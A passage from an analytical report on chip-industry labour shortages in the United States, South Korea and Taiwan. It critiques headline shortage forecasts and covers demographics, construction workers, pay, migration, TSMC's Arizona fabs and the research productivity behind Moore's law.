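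TSMC has grown so fast that most of its staff are far from retirement. Its wave of retirements will probably come in the late 2040s and 2050s, when Taiwan's smallest birth cohorts are starting work.

### The American forecast of 67,000

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast a shortage of 67,000 workers in the United States by 2030, and politicians and journalists have repeated the number since.

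Oxford Economics expected the industry to grow by 4.2 percent a year, from 345,000 jobs to about 460,000. About 85,000 of the new jobs would be for technicians, engineers and computer scientists. Chipmakers would also have to replace 153,000 people in those occupations who retired or moved to other work, bringing the total to 238,000 openings.

For supply, it compared graduates with job openings across the whole American economy. It found 20 percent too few technicians and 39 percent too few engineers and computer scientists, and applied the same percentages to chip companies:

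0.20 × 134,300 technicians + 0.39 × 69,000 engineers + 0.39 × 34,500 computer scientists ≈ 67,000

The same calculation for the new jobs alone gives a gap of about 25,000. Growth therefore accounts for 37 percent of the full gap of 67,000, and replacing people who leave accounts for the rest. The association nevertheless compared the full gap with only the new jobs and warned that 80 percent of new technical jobs could stay empty. The gap is 28 percent of all technical openings.

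Retirement accounts for only a small part of the replacement hiring. In the forecast, 11 percent of technicians leave their occupation each year, but only about 2.5 percent would retire each year if careers lasted 40 years. Most of the others change occupation, so better retention would shrink the gap even if the number of graduates stayed the same.

The forecast shortage of 67,000 workers does not reflect smaller cohorts, because the forecast held the number of graduates at its 2019–2021 average. Much of the shortage comes from career choices. About 133,000 people a year earned relevant engineering qualifications. About 108,600 remained after subtracting foreigners who go home, and only 38 percent of them took engineering jobs. If 62 percent had done so, there would have been no shortage of engineers.

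The method also assumes that chip companies are as short of staff as the average American employer. That assumption is weak because chipmakers can outbid many other industries for workers, though software companies often outbid chipmakers.

Employment has not grown as predicted either. The association's 2026 report still uses the 67,000 figure but puts direct employment at about 342,000, according to 虎嗅网's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026). At the predicted 4.2 percent a year, employment would have reached about 390,000 by early 2026. Even the low-growth scenario, which Oxford Economics considered unlikely, implied about 367,000. Chipmakers may still hire rapidly when their new fabs open, but the forecast has been so far off over three years that it should be recalculated before anyone uses it to guide policy for 2030.

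### McKinsey's larger numbers

In McKinsey's 2024 article, Wiseman and colleagues added up the planned capacity of announced American fabs, about 2.9 million wafers a year, and used staffing ratios from existing fabs to convert it into jobs. They estimated that the new fabs would need 107,000 people between 2020 and 2029. Replacing staff who quit or retired raised the total to 190,000, of whom chipmakers would need 164,000 between 2024 and 2029.

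The model assumed that the number of engineering and technician graduates would grow by 2 percent a year, that 52 percent of engineering graduates would take engineering jobs, and that 3 percent of those who did would go into the chip industry. That would produce only about 1,500 new chip engineers a year. The projected shortage was 146,000 workers if new training programs achieved nothing, and 59,000 if they met all their targets.

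Population decline cannot have caused the forecast shortage of 77,000 engineers, because the model assumes that the number of graduates grows by 2 percent a year. Its baseline supply is about 11,000 engineers over six years. If the number of graduates shrank by 2 percent a year instead, that supply would fall by 1,000 to 1,400, a small amount compared with the shortage. Raising the share of graduates who choose chipmaking from 3 to 4 percent would have a larger effect, adding about 3,700 engineers.

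The timing also suggests that the forecast shortage comes from building new fabs. McKinsey expected demand to peak in 2027, at 20,000 engineers and 17,000 technicians, and to weaken from about 2028 as companies finished staffing the announced fabs. A shortage caused by falling births would keep growing for decades.

In July 2026, McKinsey published an analysis with the SEMI Foundation, the training charity of the equipment makers' association, and the National Network for Microelectronics Education, a federally funded group of colleges and employers. It forecasts that the American chip industry will need about 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030. According to Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, these comprise 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. The analysis forecasts a supply of about 62,000 workers and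 a shortage of 127,000 to 157,000.

The two ends of this range differ by 30,000 workers. Quinn reports that federally funded programs should add about 31,000, so the higher figure is probably the shortage if those programs fail. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* (2026) points out that, for both figures, the study assumes the country keeps producing talent at its current rate. The demand for workers comes from over $390 billion of announced investment, so the shortage will be smaller if companies delay or cancel some of the planned fabs.

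According to TechEd Magazine, the study attributes the gap to training programs that are too small and poorly coordinated, a lack of teachers and cleanrooms, and students who have never heard of the work. The evidence about students is thin and includes a survey of only 25 graduates. But employers, like the forecast, rank engineers as harder to find than technicians, with 73 percent finding engineers very hard to recruit and 48 percent saying the same of technicians.

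The gap also looks smaller when compared with the workforce in related industries. McKinsey expects Arizona to be short of about 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians. Chipmakers there could fill those jobs by attracting 5 percent of the engineers and 2 percent of the technicians in related industries such as aerospace. That would be expensive and would move part of the shortage to aerospace companies, but it would keep the fabs running.

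The location of the American shortages supports the same reading. *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, lists Texas, Ohio, California, New York and Arizona as the states facing the worst shortages. Texas and Arizona have some of the fastest-growing populations in the country, and they are short of chip workers because companies are building fabs there.

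Actual shortages have been much smaller than those forecast. In 2022, near the top of a boom, American chip manufacturers were short about 13,000 workers, including 7,000 engineers, according to figures that Karsten and Koslosky collected. About 5 percent of engineering jobs were unfilled.

### South Korea's audit

South Korea's government made a different mistake. In 2022 its trade ministry forecast that the chip industry would need 127,000 additional workers by 2031. In July 2025 state auditors found that the ministry had counted only the jobs created by growth and had ignored the need to replace people who left. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't audit reveals potential 81,000 worker shortfall for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2025) gives the corrected figures:

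| | Workers, 2022–2031 |
|---|---|
| Needed for growth | 92,000 |
| Needed to replace people who leave | 89,000 |
| Total demand | 181,000 |
| Supply the education ministry planned | 151,000 |
| Overestimate in that supply | about 50,000 |
| Gap | up to 81,000 |

The education ministry had counted courses for people already in the industry, which add no workers. The auditors also cut the growth forecast by more than a quarter, so the whole increase in demand comes from replacement.

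The Japan Science and Technology Agency cites a very similar Korean shortage of 77,000 by 2031, but the agreement looks like coincidence. Subtracting 77,000 from the trade ministry's old demand forecast of 127,000 leaves a supply of 50,000, or 5,000 people a year. The agency's figure therefore appears to combine a demand forecast that was too low with a much lower estimate of supply.

The Korean gap, unlike the American ones, may be partly due to past falls in births. South Koreans who turn 22 between 2022 and 2031 come from cohorts averaging about 497,000 births, compared with 640,000 in 2000. If every cohort had been as large as the one born in 2000, and the same share had gone into chipmaking, the corrected supply would have been about 130,000 instead of 101,000, and the gap would have been about 52,000. Smaller cohorts could therefore explain at most about a third of the forecast gap.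 The share is probably lower, because the number of university places also limits how many people train for the industry.

The same calculation gives a worse result for the following decade. People born between 2015 and 2024 will turn 22 from 2037 to 2046, and there are 38 percent fewer of them. At the present rate of entry, they would provide only about 63,000 chip workers in ten years. The industry would need 89,000 just to replace workers who leave, so it would be short of workers even if it built no new fabs. To keep its workforce the same size, it would have to attract about 2.9 percent of each cohort instead of 2 percent. Samsung and SK Hynix can probably manage this, but other Korean employers will also be trying to hire more young people.

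The table compares what drives each forecast. The last column shows the most that smaller cohorts could have contributed.

| Forecast | Workers needed | Where the demand comes from | Gap | Due to smaller cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023–2030 | 238,000 | 36% growth, 64% replacement | 67,000 | None |
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2024–2029 | 164,000 | 56% new fabs, 44% replacement (for 2020–2029) | 59,000 to 146,000 | None |
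| McKinsey and partners, 2026–2030 | 189,000 | $390 billion of announced investment | 127,000 to 157,000 | None |
| South Korean auditors, 2022–2031 | 181,000 | 51% growth, 49% replacement | up to 81,000 | At most about a third |

### TSMC's share of a Taiwanese cohort

Job vacancies in Taiwan's chip industry follow chip sales much more closely than they follow births. The recruitment site 104 Job Bank counted about 35,000 openings a month in the industry in early 2022 and roughly 23,000 in 2023, when world chip sales fell. The number of young adults barely changed between those years. Advertised vacancies also don't necessarily indicate a shortage, because a company that is growing or has high turnover always has jobs to fill.

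TSMC says that its staff make up 0.54 percent of Taiwan's population aged 20 to 64, or about 80,000 people. How much of each cohort the company needs depends on four numbers:

share of cohort = W × (q + g) / C

W is the number of employees, q the fraction who leave each year, g the yearly growth in staff and C the number of people in the cohort. The table uses 80,000 employees for TSMC and 300,000 for the whole Taiwanese industry. The 5 percent rates for departures and growth are invented, and the example assumes that every new employee is a young Taiwanese person.

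| Yearly hiring | People | Share of a cohort of 200,000 | Share of a cohort of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, replacement only | 4,000 | 2% | 4% |
| TSMC, replacement and growth | 8,000 | 4% | 8% |
| Whole industry, replacement only | 15,000 | 7.5% | 15% |
| Whole industry, replacement and growth | 30,000 | 15% | 30% |

Growth of 5 percent a year raises the share of Taiwan's 22-year-olds that TSMC needs exactly as much as halving their number does. Growth starts to raise that share immediately, while the number of 22-year-olds will not halve until the decade after 2037.

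If TSMC kept adding 5 percent to its Taiwanese staff every year until 2047, it would employ about 220,000 people there and need to hire 22,000 a year, more than a fifth of everyone in Taiwan turning 22. No company could hire at that rate for long, so TSMC can keep expanding its Taiwanese staff quickly for perhaps another decade. After that, it will have to produce more with a workforce that grows slowly or not at all.

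The figures for the whole industry are probably too high, because many people who leave one chip company join another. If everyone stayed in the industry for 35 years, it would need about 8,600 new people a year, or 4.3 percent of the larger cohort and 8.6 percent of the smaller one. But fabs need workers with the right training. If a fifth of each cohort studies engineering and half of the 15,000 replacements need an engineering degree, the industry would take 19 percent of the larger cohort's engineering graduates and 38 percent of the smaller one's.

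TSMC could probably hire 4 percent of a cohort without much trouble, so a shortage caused by falling births would first affect the suppliers and other employers it can outbid.

TSMC also says that its employees had 2.2 percent of the babies born in Taiwan in 2025, but this is not evidence that they have larger families than other Taiwanese of their age. Their share of births is four times their share of people aged 20 to 64, a range that includes many people older than most parents of newborns. Nearly all of TSMC's staff are probably between 25 and 44, and the company employs roughly 1.2 percent of the 6.5 million or so Taiwanese in that age group. Each baby has two parents and presumably counts if either works at TSMC, so the company's share of births should be about 2.4 percent if its employees have children at the same rate as their peers.

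### The people who build the fabs

Chipmakers also need people to build their fabs, and the construction workforce has aged much more than the chipmaking workforce. South Korean fab projects will need more than 260,000 additional construction workers by 2030, according to 이데일리's *반도체 건설인력 26만명 필요…국토부, 삼성·SK와 대응 나서* (2026), which reported on the land ministry's effort to find them. That is one and a half times as many people as worked in the entire Korean chip industry in 2021, and roughly 13 percent of Korea's construction workforce.

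The number is so high because the companies want to build several large projects at once. Samsung is extending its Pyeongtaek site and plans six fabs at Yongin, where SK Hynix plans four, according to 财联社's *三星、SK海力士面临招工难，韩国政府计划动员退伍军人及其他人员* (2026). The four fabs in the southwest are in addition to these. The government also wants more than 1.5 million new homes around Seoul by 2030.

South Korea has plenty of builders in general. NewsTomato's *반도체는 호황인데 건설은 한파…비자발적 이직 30만명 넘어* (2026) reported that the construction industry recorded 308,663 involuntary departures in August 2026, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Almost all of these workers had temporary or daily contracts, and many probably found another site soon. But construction output fell by 4.4 percent in the first eight months of the year, so work was scarce.

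Most of the people losing these jobs cannot build a fab, which takes electricians, welders and pipefitters who can install lines for very pure gases and chemicals without contaminating them. Training a precision pipefitter takes at least one to two years, according to 财联社, and contractors hesitate to pay for it because newly trained workers often leave for a rival's project. Labor minister Kim Young-hoon told builders in November that fabs could not open on time without skilled people to connect the pipes, lay the cables and put up the cleanrooms (아이뉴스24, *반도체팹 건설 인력난에 정부 지원 확대*, 2026). The government plans to pay for more training and to bring back retired craftsmen.

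American companies have the same problem. Karsten and Koslosky cite reports that a lack of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience delayed large projects in Arizona and Ohio. Most construction apprenticeships in the United States take four years, and fewer than 35 percent of apprentices finish, according to Wiseman and colleagues. Karsten and Koslosky warn that construction crews will scatter when the current building boom ends, so chipmakers would have to assemble them again for the next one.

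In South Korea, many of those workers will have retired by then. People in their fifties and sixties make up 62.9 percent of the construction workforce (财联社), and one worker in three is at least 60 (이데일리, *더 늙어가는 건설현장…3명 중 1명 '60대 이상'*, 2026).

Low births only partly explain the trade's high share of older workers. About 45 percent of South Koreans aged 20 to 69 are over 49, so a trade that recruited evenly from every age group would have roughly that share of older workers. The other 18 percentage points come from young people choosing different jobs. Population decline and the construction slump also could not by themselves explain the shortage of young workers, according to an analysis described by 정 (2026) in *건설기술인 평균 52.4세…청년 57% "건설업 처우 나쁘다"*. In that analysis, 57 percent of young people thought the industry treated its workers badly.

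A pipefitter who is 55 in 2026 will turn 65 in 2036. If Korean construction keeps attracting so few young people, it will lose most of its present workforce by about 2040, several years before the country's smallest cohorts are old enough to work.

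## Pay, migration and factories abroad as sources of workers

SK Hynix had 36,150 employees in mid-2026, 7.5 percent more than a year earlier (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 직원, 상반기에만 평균 1.4억…내년엔 달라질 수도*). South Korea's working-age population was shrinking at the time, but an industry can keep growing if it takes a larger share of the workers, and chipmakers have plenty of money to attract them.

If Taiwan's chip industry added 2 percent to its staff of 300,000 every year, it would employ about 396,000 people by 2040. The population aged 15 to 64 will have fallen from 15.8 million in 2026 to about 12.9 million, so the share of it that the industry needs would rise from 1.9 percent to 3.1 percent. The rest of the economy would have 3 million fewer working-age people to draw on, only 96,000 of them because of chipmaking's growth. For most Taiwanese employers, aging is therefore a far bigger problem than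 competition from TSMC. The competition matters most to companies that need the same young engineers and machine technicians.

### What chip workers earn

The table compares pay in Taiwan. The national figure combines the median monthly wage of NT$39,220 in March 2026 (The Korea Times, *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth*, 2026) with the typical planned year-end bonus of 1.61 months' wages (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Employers Expand Year-End Bonus Plans to 78.5% for 2026*, 2026). The TSMC figures come from the company's 2025 sustainability report, the offer to basic production staff from 三立新聞網's *免高學歷年薪破80萬！半導體大廠急搶「這類基層」 近5成企業願加薪*, and Micron's pay from CommonWealth Magazine's *Micron’s Pay Packages Show Just How Wide Taiwan’s AI Wage Gap* (2026).

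| Group | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| Median employee in Taiwan, 2026 | about NT$530,000 |
| Technicians and operators at a large chip company, 2026 | over NT$800,000 |
| TSMC production staff in Taiwan, 2025 average | over NT$1 million |
| TSMC engineers newly hired with a master's degree, 2025 average | over NT$2 million |
| Micron entry-level engineers in Taiwan, fiscal 2026 average | about NT$2.9 million in cash |
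| Median TSMC employee worldwide, 2025 | NT$2.95 million |

The median TSMC employee therefore earned more than five times as much as the median Taiwanese employee. The gap has probably widened since, because TSMC's bonuses for the second quarter of 2026 were over 50 percent higher than a year earlier (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q2 employee bonuses rise more than 50% year-on-year* (2026)).

High pay also reduces the number of people TSMC has to recruit, because fewer employees leave. Only 2.9 percent left in 2025. At that rate, TSMC would have to replace about 2,300 of its 79,000 staff in Taiwan each year, which is 1.1 percent of a cohort of 200,000. The earlier example used a hypothetical departure rate of 5 percent, which would require 2 percent of the cohort.

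South Korea's memory makers pay even more, because they share profits with their staff. SK Hynix gives employees 10 percent of its annual operating profit, and it removed the cap on these bonuses in September 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had set aside 502 million won per employee for the year, according to 凤凰网's *SK海力士单季人均2.3亿韩元！存储双雄奖金发疯了* (2026). If profits match analysts' forecasts, the full-year figure will be 785 million won, about fifteen times what the average South Korean employee earns in a year.

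SK Hynix will pay part of this in shares. In August, it first offered to pay 60 percent in shares (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). Employees rejected that deal by 25 votes and in September accepted a revised one that pays half in cash (권 and 황, 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*).

Samsung pays 10.5 percent of its chip division's profit as bonuses, but divides it unequally. For the third quarter of 2026, 凤凰网 gives estimates of about 200 million won per employee in memory and 57 million in the foundry and chip design businesses, assuming those two businesses keep losing money. Foundry engineers can see colleagues in memory getting bonuses over three times as large, so the memory boom could leave Samsung's foundry, TSMC's main Asian rival, short of staff even if the population did not change.

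Chip companies also compete on pay within Taiwan. Four smaller chip designers pay a higher median salary than TSMC, according to *TSMC's median pay trails four smaller IC design houses, filings show* (Chen, 2026). Micron's Taiwanese union, citing the Korean bonus schemes, wants 15 percent of the company's worldwide operating profit, so a bonus agreed in South Korea can raise wages in Taichung.

### What a 30 percent raise adds to the cost of a wafer

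TSMC spent NT$396.1 billion on pay and benefits in 2025, about 10 percent of its revenue. Roughly half of that revenue was operating profit, so labor made up about a fifth of the company's costs. (This includes researchers and managers as well as the people who run the fabs.)

At 10.4 percent of revenue, a wafer that sells for $30,000 contains about $3,100 of labor. A raise of 30 percent would add

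0.30 × $3,100 = $930

to the cost of each wafer. In the earlier example, the owner of a $30 billion fab had to earn at least $20,000 per wafer. The raise would increase that minimum by 4.7 percent, compared with 20 percent for the move to a new node. TSMC could easily afford it.

A general labor shortage would cost more, because TSMC's suppliers would also have to raise wages. About $11,900 of the $20,000 pays for machines, buildings, materials and services, with the rest going to investors' returns and TSMC's own payroll. If wages make up 30 percent of that $11,900, a share invented for this example, a 30 percent raise at the suppliers would eventually add another $1,070. The total increase would be about $2,000 per wafer, or 10 percent. That is still half the cost of a new node, but TSMC would have to accept higher prices from its suppliers.

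Paying through bonuses also limits a chipmaker's losses in a slump. TSMC's board approved NT$206 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, about half of the company's spending on staff. If profits collapse, most of this expense disappears, whereas a fab's depreciation continues. But smaller bonuses make chipmaking less attractive to graduates, who may remember the bad year when they choose a career.

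### Who loses workers in Taiwan

Taiwan's older manufacturing industries say they are struggling to hire and keep skilled workers while chips and AI servers drive the economy. In *Taiwan manufacturers put 78.9% of new investment into machines as hiring fails*, Shu (2026) reports that car-parts makers, who need more electronics specialists as vehicles change, call the shortage a structural risk. Manufacturers have responded by putting most of their new investment into machines.

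Chip companies are also competing for these manufacturers' less educated workers. Chip companies advertised an average of 47,000 jobs a month in 2026, over 20 percent more than in 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search*, 2026). About 60 percent of the openings for operators and maintenance staff accept people with a degree in any subject (三立新聞網, *跟魏哲家一起上班！晶圓廠職缺高達4.7萬個 6成需求不限科系*, 2026). A machine shop that pays the national median has little chance of hiring someone whom a chip company offers 50 percent more.

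Employers in Taiwan's industry and service sectors had 296,000 vacancies at the end of June 2026, including 111,000 in manufacturing. The total was 29,000 higher than a year earlier (Labor Ministry survey, 2026). These figures are consistent with the manufacturers' complaint, but they do not measure how many people moved from other factories to chip companies. Taiwan's economy was growing by about 10 percent in 2026, which would raise vacancies almost everywhere. Restaurants and hotels, which paid an average of only NT$34,524 a month in early 2026, would have trouble hiring even without competition from fabs.

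Good pay does not fill every job either. 三立新聞網's *科技業月薪飆破10萬！每月仍缺16萬人 「不限科系」7萬起跳瘋搶人才* (2026) reports that average monthly pay in computer and optical manufacturing passed NT$100,000 in September 2026, but more than 60 percent of technology companies still found recruitment difficult, partly because some plants are remote. 陳 (2026) argues in *台灣缺工回不去了！一個職缺履歷剩十分之一，企業最需要自問的5個急迫問題* that higher pay alone no longer keeps staff and that employers must redesign the work. Baravelli similarly points to long hours and young people's desire for more free time. TSMC's low departure rate suggests that very high pay still keeps staff, but few employers can match TSMC's pay.

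### Women and older workers

Taiwan and South Korea could enlarge their workforces without more births or migrants by drawing more women into engineering. Women earn roughly a quarter of South Korea's engineering degrees. If women chose engineering as often as men do, the number of graduates would rise by half. South Korean cohorts reaching 22 between 2037 and 2046 are 38 percent smaller than those reaching 22 between 2022 and 2031, but with equal participation they would still produce about 93 percent as many engineers. The girls in the smaller cohorts were at most 11 in 2026, so schools have time to interest them in the subject. Keeping them in the industry would require working hours that parents can manage.

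Later retirement could add workers sooner. Only about two fifths of Taiwanese aged 60 to 64 work or look for work, compared with about two thirds of South Koreans and three quarters of Japanese. If Taiwan's roughly 1.7 million people of that age did so at the South Korean rate, the workforce would gain about 400,000 people, not far short of the 480,000-worker gap officially forecast for 2030. Since 2024, Taiwanese law has allowed employers and employees to agree on work beyond the normal retirement age of 65.

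Few of these people would work in a cleanroom. Most would keep doing their current jobs in shops, offices and other factories, which would leave more young people free to join chip companies. Chipmakers would benefit directly from older engineers, who could train recruits or help start new fabs.

### Foreign students and engineers

Every country in the chain has special rules for skilled foreigners. The table describes the main ones at the start of 2026.

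| Country | Main routes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A "Gold Card" lets highly paid or specialized people change employers freely; foreign graduates can stay for two years to look for work | Over 10,000 Gold Cards since 2018; over 800,000 migrant workers in lower-paid jobs |
| South Korea | Work visas for specialists; since 2025, a faster route to residence for top scientists and engineers in chips and other advanced industries | About 250,000 foreign students in 2025 |
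| Japan | A points system can give skilled workers permanent residence after one to three years | About 2.3 million foreign workers of all kinds in late 2024 |
| Netherlands | Approved employers can hire any skilled foreigner above a minimum salary, about €5,900 a month from age 30 | About 40 percent of ASML's Dutch workforce came from abroad in 2024 |
| United States | Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1B visas a year in a lottery that favors higher pay; foreign science and engineering graduates can work for up to three years after their degree | About 1.2 million foreign students and recent graduates in 2024–25 |

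These totals cover all industries, and chip engineers are a small part of each. Under Dutch rules, a company that pays enough can hire as many skilled foreigners as it wants, while American companies are limited by a fixed number of H-1B visas. In September 2025, the US government also added a $100,000 charge for many applicants living abroad. The United States trains large numbers of foreign engineers and then makes it hard for them to stay, so it could ease its shortage by changing the law.

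Taiwan has been more willing to admit factory workers than to settle engineers. Its industry federation wants more migrant factory workers, and in August 2026 it asked for rules that would admit them wherever employers need them, instead of mainly for dirty, dangerous or exhausting work, and limit their stay to 14 years (三立新聞網's *缺工焦慮！今年工總白皮書提7大主軸130項建言 籲檢討移工引進架構* (2026)). This would help chipmakers even if they hired none of the migrants, because other factories could more easily replace the workers they lose to chipmakers.

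Singapore also has very low fertility, but it remains a large chip producer, and foreigners make up nearly two fifths of its workforce. Taiwan would need a major political change to accept a similar share. Its chip industry alone would need far fewer migrants. If the industry needed 15,000 new people a year and recruited a third of them abroad, it would bring in 5,000 a year.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

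A chipmaker can also build its fabs in a country with more young people. TSMC's site in Phoenix is the largest attempt to make advanced chips outside East Asia. Its planned cost has grown from $12 billion in May 2020 to $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026 (EconoTimes, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*, 2026; Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026).

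TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in the US for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research center, but most of the money remains unspent. In December 2026 some reports, including Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026), gave $365 billion. Wei had announced $100 billion at a groundbreaking ceremony, and President Trump added it to the existing total. TSMC then told Reuters that this was the same $100 billion it had announced in July, although a White House official repeated the higher number (凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026)).

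In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers had experience installing chipmaking machines. It sent specialists from Taiwan, and volume production began in late 2024 after all. TSMC first planned to open the second fab in 2026, then moved the date to 2028, and now aims to make 3-nanometer chips there from the third quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*, 2026). TSMC's chairman at the time linked the second fab's delay to customer demand and American subsidies, so a shortage of workers explains only part of the project's delays.

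In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that the first fab's yield, the share of chips that work, was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The comparison comes from the company and covers early production of a process that engineers in Taiwan had already perfected. But it is good evidence against the idea that only Taiwanese workers in Taiwan can run an advanced fab.

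Workers from Taiwan helped a great deal in Phoenix, where they made up about half of TSMC's roughly 2,200 employees in 2024. At the end of 2025, TSMC had about 5,300 people in North America, or 5.8 percent of its staff, while 86 percent worked in Taiwan. The first three fabs should employ 6,000 people, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026), and Wei expects the new plants to create 18,000 jobs at TSMC.

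Whether Arizona relieves the pressure on Taiwan depends on where the workers for those 18,000 jobs come from. TSMC would have to send 9,000 people, or 11 percent of its Taiwanese workforce, if half of them came from Taiwan, and 1,800, or 2.3 percent, if a tenth did. In 2026, advertisements in Taiwan for chip jobs in the United States and Canada were at their highest in several years, so the transfers have not ended.

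The United States has enough young people to staff TSMC's Arizona site. About 4 million Americans turn 22 each year, and if TSMC hired 18,000 people over ten years, it would need less than 0.05 percent of each cohort. The site also attracts people from other states. Around 100,000 people move to Arizona each year, according to local estimates (Lee, 2026, *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west*).

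Experienced managers are harder to find. At a forum on September 15, 2026, co-chief operating officer Y.J. Mii described a talent management gap in TSMC's overseas expansion (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). The gap is unsurprising because TSMC has built nearly all its advanced fabs in Taiwan. A technician can learn the job in a year or two, but someone who has brought several fabs into production has usually spent fifteen or twenty years doing so, mostly in Taiwan. Opening several American fabs at once spreads that small group more thinly, so the Arizona fabs may make Taiwan's shortage of senior engineers slightly worse for the next few years.

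Building abroad is also an expensive way to find workers. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years. On its 2025 revenue, that would be $3.7 billion to $4.9 billion a year, enough to raise every employee's pay by 29 to 38 percent. TSMC is unlikely to accept this cost only to find staff. It says it is expanding because American customers want more chips, and tariffs and subsidies also give it reasons to build there. If other governments want chip factories in countries with growing populations, they will probably have to pay for them too.

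TSMC's other large foreign projects are not in places with a plentiful supply of young people either. It has built a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and is building one in Dresden, Germany, both in aging countries. In Kumamoto it offered graduates starting pay well above the local norm, which drew the same complaints from other employers as in Taiwan.

### Whether this only moves the shortage

Chip countries often recruit from one another. Skilled Taiwanese leave for Singapore, Japan, China and the United States, according to Baravelli. Taiwan offers chip engineering scholarships to students from Singapore, where the birth rate is almost as low. Taylor Roundtree, a McKinsey partner, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the American industry as a whole does not have enough skilled people and that no company could solve the problem alone. If TSMC hires an engineer from Intel, it eases its own shortage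 by adding to Intel's.

The objection is correct about experienced engineers, whose number is nearly fixed for several years, but not over twenty years, because people from outside the industry can learn the work. India alone should gain about 150 million people of working age by 2050, four times as many as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan will lose together. Its colleges produce roughly 1.5 million engineering graduates a year. Many are poorly trained, but even if only one in ten were good enough, that would be ten times the 15,000 annual recruits in the Taiwanese example.

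Chipmakers have so far made little use of this supply. TSMC employs people of 64 nationalities, but over 98 percent of its staff come from Taiwan, mainland China, the United States and Japan. At most about 1,800 come from other places, including India and Southeast Asia. Language is one obstacle, since much of the work in Taiwanese fabs is done in Mandarin. Foreign engineers can also choose to work in Singapore or the United States instead.

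India and Southeast Asian countries will also want to employ their own engineers. India is building its first large commercial fab, for older kinds of chips, and already designs many chips for foreign companies. Malaysia aims to train 60,000 chip engineers under a plan announced in 2024, and Vietnam aims for 50,000 by 2030. These programs leave fewer people for Taiwan to hire, but they increase the number of chip engineers worldwide, and the supply of AI hardware depends on that total. So far they serve mainly chip design, packaging and older nodes, and no company makes leading-edge processors in India or Southeast Asia.

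An Indian graduate who joined TSMC in 2030 could have over ten years of experience by the time Taiwan's small cohorts reach the job market in the 2040s. If TSMC waited until then to recruit abroad, it would be short of senior people to train the newcomers.

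## The number of researchers and the pace of chip improvement

A fab can run for years with a constant number of workers, but each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip has taken more researchers than the one before. If that continues, progress will slow as soon as the number of researchers stops growing, even if it never falls.

### How much research Moore's law has needed

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated technical progress as the product of two numbers:

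growth rate of the technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate for chips comes from Moore's law. A transistor count that doubles every two years grows by 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. The economists treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.

The economists calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the average wage of highly skilled workers in the United States. A researcher who earns twice that average therefore counts as two people, and spending on test wafers or laboratory machines also raises the count.

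By 2014 the effective number of researchers was more than 18 times as large as in the early 1970s, having grown about 6.7 percent a year, or doubled every ten years. Because chips improved no faster than before, research productivity must have fallen by about 94 percent. Clancy argues in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the paper became famous because it found rising research needs in many unrelated fields.

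### Criticisms of the measure

The relationship between research spending and chip improvement depends on which companies are counted. In 2020, the science blog Nintil found that Intel dominated the spending data, which also included companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices that had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Intel may simply have become bad at research, since AMD, which has its chips made at TSMC, raised its research spending much less and improved its processors much more.

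Nintil then repeated the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015 while American skilled wages nearly doubled, so the effective number of researchers rose about eightfold, or 10.5 percent a year. That is faster than the average in the original study, so research productivity still falls when Intel is excluded. American wages are a doubtful measure of the cost of Taiwanese research, but adjusting for inflation instead gave almost the same result. Nintil also cites a later study that found falling research productivity among German and Chinese companies.

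Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, instead disputes the use of constant exponential growth as the baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as many transistors as the first, with only 25 times as many researchers by the draft's estimate. By that measure, researchers have become far more productive. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder". But a new node costs more than the last one, and customers pay for it only if the chips are better by a worthwhile percentage. The industry therefore needs proportional gains, which take more research each time.

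*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) raises a more serious problem with dividing one growth rate by another, a method it calls "naive" and suitable only for rough estimates. Chip progress may owe a lot to work in optics, chemistry or software that nobody counts as chip research. Extra spending may also raise researchers' pay instead of producing more research. The paper found that, in several other fields, a model in which research effort had no effect fitted the data about as well as one in which it did. The same doubt applies to Moore's law, because two curves that rise smoothly together for 43 years cannot show how much one depends on the other.

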